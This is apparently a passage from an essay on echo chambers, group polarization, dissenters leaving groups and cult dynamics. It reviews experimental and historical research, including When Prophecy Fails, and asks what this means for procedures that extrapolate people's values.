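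Nguyen acknowledges that a reboot may be psychologically impossible, and that members have little reason to attempt one because their beliefs already explain everything they hear. Black's story suggests that a trusted outsider can supply the reason. Someone in a hostile movement would expect to be shunned, not invited to dinner, and as with Nora, the unexpected response is the one that should cause doubt. But Black is only one person who left, and people who befriended an outsider and stayed are less likely to become well known. Black also began to trust Stevenson before giving up the old beliefs, so the case supports friendship with outsiders better than it supports suspending all beliefs at once.

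Philosophers also disagree about Kelly's principle. Kelly imagines two experts, Smith and Jones, who would each warn you about the other. A coin toss decides which one you meet first, and Kelly thinks it would be irrational to let the coin decide what you believe. Begby agrees about this case, but suspects that the principle fails when much of the evidence is about the reliability of other evidence, as warnings are. Even if he is right, that does not help the teenager, who met the echo chamber first only by accident of birth.

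A more serious problem is that people who start again must relearn things in some order. If the teenager gives everyone equal trust and speaks to the cult leader first, the leader can repeat the warning about ghosts, and the reboot will have achieved nothing. To avoid this, the teenager would have to hear from several sources before believing what any of them says about the others.

Carey and Ventham's argument raises a further difficulty, because if everyone belongs to many echo chambers, a person who leaves one is still inside others. Nobody can judge a new source without relying on some beliefs they already have. It may be more realistic to suspend only the beliefs about critics and see whether the doctrine survives without those beliefs.

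### Reflection that begins inside the group

Suppose someone tries to extrapolate Nora's values by giving a simulated Nora a large library and a thousand years to read it. She still believes the leader's warning. If she treats the critics as independent, reading ten of them raises her confidence in the doctrine from 80 to about 96 per cent. Without the warning, two critics would have lowered it to 20 per cent. If the doctrine is false, more information and time therefore make the result worse.

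Running the simulation many times would not reveal the problem. Each simulated Nora starts with the same distrust, so they may all reach the same conclusion. Their agreement would be no better evidence for that conclusion than agreement among people who had copied one another's answers.

The procedure could correct Nora's beliefs directly, as Yudkowsky's helper does when he knows which box holds Fred's diamond. This should work if she distrusts critics because she thinks they take bribes or obey ghosts, since those are mistakes of fact. But she may think that anyone who rejects the doctrine is morally corrupt, and that corrupt people are poor judges of right and wrong. The designers could not correct that belief without taking a side on the doctrine. They could reset her trust instead, but then they would have to decide how much she should trust each source, and that decision may determine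 what she ends up valuing.

A procedure can also come to include a reason for discounting its critics. Suppose it gives more weight to people who agreed with its earlier conclusions, on the grounds that they have proved reliable. Anyone who disagreed then has less influence on the next conclusion, even if the earlier ones were mistaken. This can happen without anyone intending it. It is the same mistake as choosing Paleo enthusiasts as advisers and then counting their agreement as evidence.

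Value extrapolation is especially vulnerable because it is supposed to produce values that people do not hold yet. Its defenders should expect people today to object to some of the results, just as the hunter-gatherer Fred might object to the values of his future selves. If the defenders think objections are at least as likely when the procedure has worked as when it has failed, hearing that someone objects will never make them less confident, as with Nora. They would have to consider what the objection is and whether the objector has noticed something the procedure missed.

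## What happens when like-minded people reflect together

Nora could hear her group's critics but had learned to distrust them. In other groups, no one warns members about outsiders, but members still rarely hear from them because people choose friends, churches and political meetings where others already agree. When members of such a group discuss a question on which they lean the same way, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Psychologists call this group polarization.

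### The first experiments

In 1961 James Stoner gave people stories about someone choosing between a safe option and a risky one, such as keeping a secure job or joining a new company that might fail. Each person wrote down how likely success would have to be before they would recommend the risk. They then discussed the story in a group and agreed on an answer. The groups accepted more risk than their members had on average, and psychologists named the effect the "risky shift", according to an EBSCO overview of this research. The name proved too narrow, because some stories made most people lean towards caution, and discussing those made them more cautious.

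Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes how the students rated their opinions alone, discussed them until the group agreed on a rating, and then rated them alone again. They began with a good opinion of President de Gaulle and a poor opinion of Americans. Brauer and colleagues (1995) report that discussion strengthened both opinions. The second private rating matters because people may accept a group's rating out of politeness, but have less reason to be polite when answering alone.

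### How good reasoning can push everyone the same way

In the 1970s Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained polarization by the arguments people exchange. Each person knows only some of the arguments about a question, and people who lean one way mostly know arguments for that side. When they talk to each other, most of the new arguments they hear favour the side they were already on.

Suppose there are ten arguments about whether a town should close its zoo, five for closing it and five against. All ten are sound and independent. Each argument for closing doubles the odds that closing is right, and each argument against halves them. Someone who started undecided and learned all ten would still be 50 per cent sure that closing is right. Hana, Joel and Petra each know only two or three of the arguments.

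| | Arguments for closing | Arguments against | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1, 2 | 6 | 67% | 94% |
| Joel | 3, 4 | none | 80% | 94% |
| Petra | 1, 3, 5 | none | 89% | 94% |

Once they have talked, all three know the five arguments for closing and one against. The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of closing, so each of them is 94 per cent sure of it. They now agree, and each is more confident than any of them was before. If three opponents of closing knew arguments 6 to 10 and argument 1 between them, an equally careful discussion would leave each of them 6 per cent sure of it.

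In Hales's model of an echo chamber, people become more confident because others have, and this can continue every week. Hana, Joel and Petra instead counted every argument once, so meeting again next week would change nothing. Joel and Petra also heard the argument against closing for the first time, and gave it full weight.

The three would have agreed even if all ten arguments had come up, but on 50 per cent instead of 94. So they cannot tell from their agreement whether any arguments were missing. Whoever chose them for their shared view also unintentionally kept out most of the arguments on the other side, without silencing anyone. The three could allow for this if they thought about why they were brought together. They should expect the arguments they have not heard to be mostly against closing, though they cannot know how strong those arguments are.

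A group can also hear more arguments for one side when nobody has chosen its members for their views. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. Juries that awarded money systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman think this happened because jurors find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. A moral view that is easy to defend in conversation might gain support in the same way, whether or not it is right.

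### Keeping up with the group

The other main explanation is that people compare themselves with each other. Petra may think of herself as someone who cares about animals more than most people do. In a group where everyone wants to close the zoo, her opinion is ordinary, so she adopts a more extreme one to keep seeing herself that way. If others do the same, the group's average opinion becomes more extreme too, even if nobody gives a reason for changing it.

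There is evidence for both explanations. In some experiments, people shifted after merely learning one another's positions, although usually less than after a discussion. The exchange of arguments can't easily explain this, unless learning a position leads people to think of arguments for it themselves. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes were at work and that arguments usually had the larger effect.

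Both explanations predict the same shift in like-minded groups, so Vinokur and Burnstein studied groups divided into two camps of similar size. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* explains that comparison should drive the camps apart, since each member would try to represent their own side well. If arguments cause the shift, the camps should move closer together, because each has arguments the other lacks. In the zoo example, both camps would end up at 50 per cent. The camps in the experiment did move closer together.

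Brauer and colleagues studied another cause, people repeating their own opinions during a discussion. Someone who tells a group four times that the zoo is cruel may come to believe it more firmly without hearing anything new.

If members shift because they are missing arguments, a reflection procedure that supplies those arguments should help, but if the cause is comparison or repetition, they could still shift after reading every argument.

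### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested like-minded groups on political questions. They recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened out people who didn't fit their city's reputation, such as anyone from Boulder who liked Dick Cheney, the Republican vice president at the time.

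The researchers formed ten groups, usually of six people, and never mixed people from the two cities. The groups discussed three questions: whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Each group talked for about fifteen minutes and tried to reach a decision. Participants gave their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

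On all three questions, the average opinion in Boulder became more liberal and the average in Colorado Springs more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart than they had started. Boulder's participants, for example, already supported the treaty and came to support it more. Many of those from Colorado Springs had been roughly neutral, but were firmly against it after talking to one another.

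Members of the same group also disagreed much less after the discussions, even in their anonymous answers. Before the discussions, they had often differed a good deal, despite the screening. In both cities, group members heard each other out and came to agree, but the groups in one city agreed on the opposite of what the groups in the other did. Someone who saw only one group listen to each other and reach agreement might have thought its members had reflected well.

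The experiment was small, and the opinions of six people who have just talked to each other are not six independent results. It also had no control group that answered the questions twice without a discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that people's opinions tend to move closer together merely because they answer the same survey a second time. That could account for some of the new agreement within each city, but we would not expect it to move the cities in opposite directions. The experiment had no mixed groups either, so it cannot prove on its own that the shifts happened because the members were alike.

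### When there is a right answer

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked questions of fact, whose answers could be marked right or wrong, unlike the opinions from Colorado. Examples were how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is and how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The researchers recruited 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, and paid them for accurate answers.

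Each student sat alone at a computer and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest. The students didn't discuss the questions, and nobody could earn anything by agreeing with others.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more alike, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident.

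A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how this can happen:

Squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 110 and two people guess 80 and 120. Their average is 100, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500, and the variance of their guesses is 400. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise their own to 95 and 105. Their average squared error falls to 125 and the variance to 25, so the squared error of their average is still 100.

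The members are closer to the truth on average, as Simon Farrell found when he reanalysed the Zurich data. But someone who asks these two people for advice is now worse off. Their first guesses would have correctly suggested that the answer was between 80 and 120, but their revised guesses wrongly suggest that it is between 95 and 105.

Other researchers doubted the claim that seeing others' answers does not make a group more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which feedback from other people improved estimates. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement he would have expected. Lorenz and colleagues themselves mention that the group's error fell slightly.

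Becker ran a larger experiment in which 1,360 people estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Most belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one randomly chosen person had many more than the rest. A control group answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

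| | Fall in the spread of answers | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | 3% | No significant change |
| Equal connections | 43% | Fell by 10% |
| One central person | 42% | No reliable change |

Agreement rose by almost the same amount in both kinds of network, so it could not be used to tell them apart, but only the equal networks reliably became more accurate. In the others, the group moved towards the central person's first guess, which helped if that guess pulled the average towards the truth and did harm if it pulled the average away.

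The equal networks improved because people whose first guesses were good tended to revise less, so the others moved towards those guesses. But in a second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate while the group's average did not.

Whether equal influence is best for a group depends on how common wildly high guesses are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those from Zurich and Becker's networks. Groups did better with equal influence when hardly anyone guessed wildly high. When a few people did, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because an equal average gives every wild guess its full weight.

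Becker and two colleagues also tried questions that Republicans and Democrats tend to answer differently, and grouped people only with members of their own party. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that both parties' answers became more accurate and closer to each other.

These participants exchanged numbers rather than arguments, which may be why the result looks like the opposite of what happened in Colorado. People who exchange arguments can end up beyond their group's most extreme member, as Hana, Joel and Petra did, but people who only move towards the group's average cannot. The questions also had right answers, and the people whose answers were closer held on to them more firmly. Nobody knows whether the same is true of values. Otto had defended tormenting animals for twenty years, and in a network that firmness alone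 would have pulled others towards him.

### Groups that did not become more extreme

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polls in 1988, and the first took place in Britain in 1994. They are meant to show what the public would think if it could consider an issue properly. The organisers recruit a representative sample, send everyone a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and put them in small moderated groups, which can question a panel of experts. Participants answer the same survey before and after.

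In 2019 more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel near Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, as part of a poll called America in One Room. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. This is strong evidence that discussing politics need not drive people apart, but the groups included people from both parties, so it doesn't show what happens when like-minded people talk.

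In the first of two Finnish experiments, which Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published in 2015, about 200 people discussed immigration. The researchers asked for their opinions beforehand and then assigned them at random either to a mixed group or to a group that shared their view. Every group had a trained facilitator and rules about giving reasons and respecting one another's opinions. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and people who had opposed immigration became more favourable to it even after talking only to others who opposed it.

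In the second experiment, by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), like-minded groups discussed the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups had a facilitator and rules, while others talked freely. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. Because the researchers varied the rules themselves, this is better evidence that the rules mattered than any comparison between Finland and Colorado. *The Empty Chair* (2025) also concludes that like-minded groups need not polarize if their discussion has the right structure.

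A move towards the middle is not always a success. A rule requiring respect may make people reconsider a harsh opinion, or may only make them reluctant to express it. The participants who became more favourable to immigration might have thought of considerations they had neglected, or they might have left out their real objections because a facilitator was listening, and their survey answers would look the same in either case.

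The overall evidence is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization. About half of the papers reported an increase in polarization, and half reported a decrease.

### Who changed places

Goyal and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring too little. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and after a discussion the ratings are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The four people may have stayed in the same order, with the two lowest ratings rising and the highest falling. Or the person who gave it 2 may now give it 6, and the person who gave it 8 may now give it 5. Agreement rose by the same amount in both cases, but in the second some people changed sides.

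Kendall's rank correlation measures the difference. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who rated the proposal higher before still does so afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

If everyone keeps their place, τ is 1. If four people's ratings change from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 6, 4, 7 and 5, three of the six pairs reverse order and τ is 0.

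Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one about virtual worlds with 6,342 respondents and one about generative AI with 1,529. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate or only answer the surveys. τ was lower among those who deliberated on 97 per cent of the questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second. The opinions of those who deliberated sometimes became more alike and sometimes less. The opinions of those who only answered the surveys consistently became more alike, although they had received no briefing and talked to nobody.

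So agreement increased most regularly among the people who had the least to learn from. That is a good reason not to measure how well people have reflected by how much they agree.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that when participants change places more, they may be weighing reasons and not merely conforming. But conformity could also make them change places, because they talked in separate rooms of about five to twelve people. If one person in an enthusiastic room raised their rating of a proposal from 4 to 7, and another in a sceptical room lowered theirs from 6 to 4, they would have changed places because each conformed to a different room. To rule this out, one would have to look at changes within each room as well as across the whole poll.

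A third poll, held at American colleges and universities in 2021, matched opinions with transcripts of 116 group discussions. Opinions moved further towards a proposal in groups that voiced more support for it. This link was stronger where speakers supported their points with examples and experiences, but not where they said something new. That fits poorly with Burnstein and Vinokur's explanation, in which Joel became more confident because he heard arguments he had not known. But all the groups had received a briefing, so participants may have known the most important arguments before anyone spoke. The study was also observational, so it cannot show that the examples caused the change.

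### What made the difference

The groups in Colorado and those in deliberative polls differed in at least three ways. The polls recruited people of all opinions, gave them the arguments on both sides, and used a moderator, so we can't tell which of these mattered by comparing the two. The Finnish experiments suggest that rules and a facilitator can be enough even if everyone in the group agrees.

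The zoo example shows why a briefing might work. If Hana, Joel and Petra receive a booklet with all four missing arguments, they will end up at 50 per cent without meeting an opponent. If it contains only two, they will end up at 80 per cent and believe they have heard the other side, which may make them less likely to look for the remaining arguments. Whoever writes the booklet then has much of the influence that previously came from choosing the members.

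Better preparation may not help much if nobody in the group disagrees. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans read a short, neutral summary of the basic facts about a policy and then discuss it online in groups of three. The researchers tried to include a supporter and an opponent in every group, but for two of the three policies they could not recruit enough people on one side. More than half of the groups that discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting had members from only one side.

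The study mainly tested whether a chatbot could prepare people for the discussion. For seven minutes, it asked them what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone might reasonably disagree. It gave no opinions of its own. The discussions that followed scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard scale for justification, respect and willingness to look for common ground, but this improvement came from the groups with both sides. The topic may partly explain this, because most of the one-sided groups were discussing public broadcasting. The preparation may also have helped those groups less because they had no opponents to listen to.

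Reflecting alone has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to defend their views to others, so someone thinking alone will mostly find more arguments for what they already believe. If that is right, sending Petra home for a year to think about the zoo may have much the same effect as another meeting with Hana and Joel. But the task she is given matters. In a 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less extreme in their views because they discovered how little they understood.

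Groups can polarize even when nobody wants to defend themselves or impress others. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents that aimed only for accuracy but had little information about how reliable their sources were, and the agents still polarized. The network and a common way of judging sources both contributed, and each made the other's effect worse. The problem grew with the size of the network.

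Simulations can also fail to reproduce the effect. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* put simulated people through a version of Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. The researchers gave them various rules of behaviour. Earlier theories predicted that four of these rules would increase polarization, but none of the four did. One of them, which encouraged agents to express their values, only made them talk more. A designer who tested a reflection procedure on agents like these might conclude that like-minded groups are safe, when human groups would have polarized.

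### Extreme views and mistaken ones

Most of these discussions lasted minutes or hours, between ordinary people who had only just met. No such experiment has lasted ten years or used participants trained to look for objections. Longer reflection would give people more time to find the missing arguments for themselves, but also more time to repeat their own. Outside the laboratory, members who disagree can also leave, which makes a group more uniform even if nobody changes their mind. The experiments are evidence that talking among the like-minded often shifts opinions and increases agreement, but they don't measure how large the shift would be in a procedure that lasted for years.

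An extreme opinion can also be right. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. They were like-minded, and most people in power thought their aim extreme. If their meetings made them more certain that the trade was wrong, that was a change in the right direction. A procedure that pulled every group back towards average opinion would have made their judgement worse.

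The same is true of Hana, Joel and Petra. They are too confident at 94 per cent only because there are four more arguments against closing the zoo that they haven't heard. If the one they had heard was the only good one, 94 per cent would be exactly right, and their discussion would have been an efficient way to get there. The discussion would be the same in either case, so to find out which case they are in, they have to look for arguments outside the group. The people most likely to know those arguments are the ones who want to keep the zoo.

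## What happens when dissenters leave or are pushed out

A group can also lose members who know the arguments on the other side. Suppose the campaign to close the zoo now has five members, who each rate how strongly they want it closed on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average is 6, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from it, is 8. If the two members with the lowest ratings leave, the average rises to 8 and the variance falls to about 2.7, although nobody has changed their mind.

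Selective departure is a change in a group's average view caused by who leaves. Someone who saw only the averages from before and after the departures might think the members had talked each other into a stronger view, as people do in group polarization.

One departure can also lead to another. Suppose members leave if their rating is more than a certain distance below the average, and nobody leaves for being above it. The member at 6 used to be exactly average but is now two points below, as the member at 4 was before leaving, and so could leave too.

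| Distance below average that members tolerate | Who leaves, in order | Who remains | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nobody | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 2, then 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 2 and 4, then 6 | 8, 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4, then 6, then 8 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the member at 4 would have stayed if the member at 2 had. The departures stop when everyone who remains is close enough to the new average. New recruits could also stop them by lowering the average, but in the third row a recruit at 4 would be three points below the new average and would soon leave too.

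The average rises only because the members who leave are all below it. If members also left for being more than 2.5 points above the average, the members at 2 and 10 would both go. The variance would again fall to about 2.7, but the average would stay at 6. In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2008) give a reason to expect one-sided departures: people who are more extreme than average in the direction their group favours tend to be admired for it, so they have less reason to leave. They also note that one person can seldom hold out against a unanimous majority, but two or more sometimes can. When the member at 2 leaves, the member at 4 loses an ally and is also further below the new average.

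In 2007 Yudkowsky compared the departure of dissenters to letting the fastest atoms escape from a trap, which leaves the rest colder. His essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes a mailing list on which a few social democrats kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of the rest stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone planned this. The account is one participant's recollection, but it shows that people can push dissenters out without formally expelling anyone.

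### Leaving or objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

Protest from within can weaken when critics leave. Hirschman saw Nigeria's state railway perform badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing them did not force it to improve. Hirschman also noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, where they caused less trouble.

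Hirschman thought that members who are loyal to an organisation will try to change it before they leave. Their complaints also carry more weight if they are able to leave. A group may therefore hear the most dissent when leaving is possible but not so easy that everyone does it at the first disagreement. Hirschman argued from examples and economic reasoning, and did not measure how easy leaving would have to be for this to happen.

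Members who can neither leave nor safely object may go quiet. If the campaigners whose ratings are 2 and 4 stay but stop speaking, the average of the five private ratings is still 6, but the average of the ratings anyone hears is 8, the same as if the two had left.

### Demands that drive out the half-committed

Sometimes a group's demands determine who leaves. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, explained why groups with strange requirements can thrive even if all their members are rational. Church members work together to produce much of what they enjoy, such as lively services and help in hard times. This attracts free-riders, who enjoy the benefits and contribute little. A church can't easily measure effort, but it can require something visible and burdensome, such as wearing unusual clothing or giving up alcohol. People who wanted only a little from the church then find membership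 isn't worth the trouble. As Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) explains, the free-riders leave and the remaining members get more from the group.

Iannaccone's argument is about effort, but heavy demands can also screen out doubters. Suppose membership is worth 100 to someone if the group's doctrine is true and nothing if it is false. If the group's demands are a burden of 30 on the same scale, she should stay as long as she is more than 30 per cent sure of the doctrine. If the burden rises to 70, everyone who is less than 70 per cent sure has a reason to leave, even though the group has neither forbidden doubt nor answered any of the doubters' reasons.

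*Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested the screening idea in a laboratory. Participants could invest money privately or contribute to a shared fund, and they could choose to join groups in which private investments earned less. Free-riders tended to refuse, while people willing to contribute if others did tended to join. These groups produced more and left their members better off despite the cost. Part of the gain came from who joined, and the rest came from members contributing more because their private investments earned less. The participants had no doctrine to doubt, so the experiment supports Iannaccone's point about effort better than it supports the extension to belief.

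Churches provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Lutherans give more money and attend more regularly in Alabama, where there are few of them, than in Minnesota, where there are many. One explanation is that leaders of small groups have to work harder because they face more competition. But Olson (2008), in *Why Do Small Religious Groups Have More Committed Members?*, reports that where a denomination was rare, its ministers worked about the same hours as where it was common, and its congregations ran no more recruitment programmes.

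Olson's own explanation is turnover. Members of a small group have more friends outside it and are more likely to marry outsiders, which makes it easier for members to leave and outsiders to join. The least committed members are the most likely to leave, and those who join tend to be the most committed of the potential recruits. A congregation can therefore become more committed without persuading anyone to do more. Olson found that turnover was one of the best predictors of how much members gave and how often they attended.

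This makes newcomers less likely to restore the range of views a group has lost, because they select themselves too. But the data are observational, and members of a small minority may also give more because they depend on each other more. Giving and attending more is also different from holding more extreme opinions. A Lutheran in Alabama who attends every service may hold the same beliefs as one in Minnesota who often misses them.

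### Why some doubters stay

Groups can lose dissent even when doubters stay. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich studied members who stayed. She compared Heaven's Gate, a religious group in which 39 people died by suicide in 1997, with the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist group in California. She drew on her own experience as a member of the party for about ten years, interviews with former members and the groups' own documents.

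Lalich argues that such members still make choices, but within a belief system meant to explain everything. The system sets the goal and the standards for judging progress towards it, which a leader and fellow members apply every day. Within the system, doubt is a sign of personal weakness, so a member who has doubts does not ask whether the doctrine is wrong. She can work harder or confess. Leaving would mean giving up the purpose of her life, so she hardly considers it.

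The account explains why an intelligent person might stay in a group that harms her. But it rests on two groups that Lalich chose because they were extreme, and much of its evidence comes from former members' recollections. It also has to explain why the party's members voted in the mid-1980s to expel their leader and dissolve the party, which they could not have done if their choices had been so narrow that dissent was impossible.

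Members also stay because of each other. McCauley and Moskalenko cite Robert White's interviews with 30 long-term members of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party. Solidarity with the group was one of the two strongest forces that kept them going through arrests and attacks. One republican said he sometimes thought he was mad to carry on, but had been to too many friends' funerals to turn his back. So the people who remain in a shrinking group are not always its strongest believers.

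### Groups that shrink under pressure

McCauley and Moskalenko list twelve ways people and groups become more willing to use political violence. One, which they call condensation, begins when the police break up an illegal march or sit-in. Most of the protesters decide the risk is too great and give up. A few become more committed and do something more drastic, the police respond more harshly, and more people drop out. If 1,000 people marched and four in five dropped out at each of three rounds, eight would remain.

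According to McCauley and Moskalenko, the Red Brigades in Italy, the Red Army Faction in Germany and the Weather Underground in the United States all formed from student protest movements in this way. But departures alone cannot explain how extreme these groups became, because the remaining members also changed. Volker Speitel, who had supported imprisoned members of the Red Army Faction, said he decided to take up arms when one of them, Holger Meins, died on hunger strike.

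Once a group has gone underground, its members can trust only one another. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that people rely on agreement with others to settle questions such as what is worth dying for. Someone who belongs to several groups can compare their answers, but someone whose whole social world is one small cell has only the cell's answer, which can come to justify violence. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026), the latest version of their list of mechanisms, also includes losing one's social ties, which can open a person to new ideas and new comrades.

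When members of a small, close group disagree, the group may split or expel the minority. The Irish Republican Army split into several rival factions, some of which attacked each other. Splitting can make each group more united without anyone changing their opinion. If the five campaigners divide into one group at 2 and 4 and another at 6, 8 and 10, the variance falls from 8 to 1 in the first group and about 2.7 in the second.

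People outside a group sometimes restrain it. When the IRA attacked targets that its sympathisers would not accept, it apologised and chose its targets more narrowly for a time, because it needed their support. A group that needs nothing from moderates has no such reason to listen to them.

McCauley and Moskalenko mostly interpret cases that other researchers had collected. They acknowledge that there is no good research on what determines who drops out and who carries on, and that systematic data on splits are lacking.

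### The Seekers

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a famous account of a group under pressure. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, the Seekers, by pretending to believe her.

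When no aliens came, Martin announced a new message early on 21 December that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Festinger and colleagues reported that members who had waited together kept their faith and began seeking publicity, which they had previously avoided. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. On their account, people who had given up jobs for the prophecy could not bear to admit it was false, so they looked for converts to reassure themselves.

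In his essay, Yudkowsky offers selective departure as another explanation. If the most sceptical members leave when the spaceship fails to arrive, the remaining group will be more fervent on average, even if no individual has become more fervent.

Both explanations assume that the group became more fervent. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that it did not. Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar, not the philosopher of the same name who wrote about the order of evidence. He used UFO magazines from the time and Festinger's papers, which according to Bunk became available in early 2025.

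Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to magazines about the prophecy, and the researchers noted that he and others worked hard to convert five visiting teenagers. The group dissolved soon after the flood failed to come. Martin later taught new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but Kelly found nothing about the prophecy in them.

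The researchers had also influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the crucial night, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to need help with his doubts, which prompted Laughead to give a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

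The researchers also changed the group's membership. Martin took the unexpected arrival of two observers as independent confirmation of her beliefs. Adding people who pretend to agree raises a group's apparent agreement, just as removing people who disagree does.

Some of Kelly's conclusions go further than his evidence. He says that belief in the prophecy died, but he accepts that members kept believing for at least a few days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. Kelly quotes Laughead as saying in 1955, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted," and treats this as backtracking, but Laughead could also have been reinterpreting the prophecy to save it. The Debrief, as quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), reported that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments completely overturn the older account. Even so, his evidence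 makes it unsafe to cite the Seekers as a group strengthened by the failure of its prophecy.

The evidence that some people left is better, because Festinger and colleagues wanted to show that belief persists and had no motive to invent people who lost it. According to the 1956 book, several followers drifted away as deadlines passed, including a woman who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. The book also says that 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, where Laughead lived. Eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and eighteen were hardly members. If the eighteen stopped attending, the heavily committed would rise from 24 to 53 per cent of the East Lansing group even if no one's beliefs changed.

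The group broke up even though committed members had become a larger share of it. This case cannot establish whether the departures made anyone more extreme, because the researchers were steering those who remained. In 1957 Festinger described the group as 25 to 30 people who believed completely. This description left out the doubters whom the book had counted a year earlier and made the group look united.

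### Careful reasoners in closed groups

Studying how reasoning goes wrong does not always keep a group safe. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) looks at small groups within the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. Brennan considers the community as a whole remarkably functional, but says that perhaps half a dozen small groups in it developed very strange beliefs. In some of them people were badly hurt.

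Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its research groups came to believe in demons, at first as a metaphor for mental processes. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught that people's motives are nearly always selfish. The Zizians, a loose group with an unusual theory of how to respond to threats, are connected to six violent deaths.

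Brennan's interviewees often described groups that spoke mainly to their own members and dismissed dissidents as ignorant or evil. When a member of Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several other followers what they thought. If three said he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector. She would hear one sincere person defend the leader and never learn that the other three agreed with her. If each of four followers independently has a 25 per cent chance of taking the leader's side, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent.

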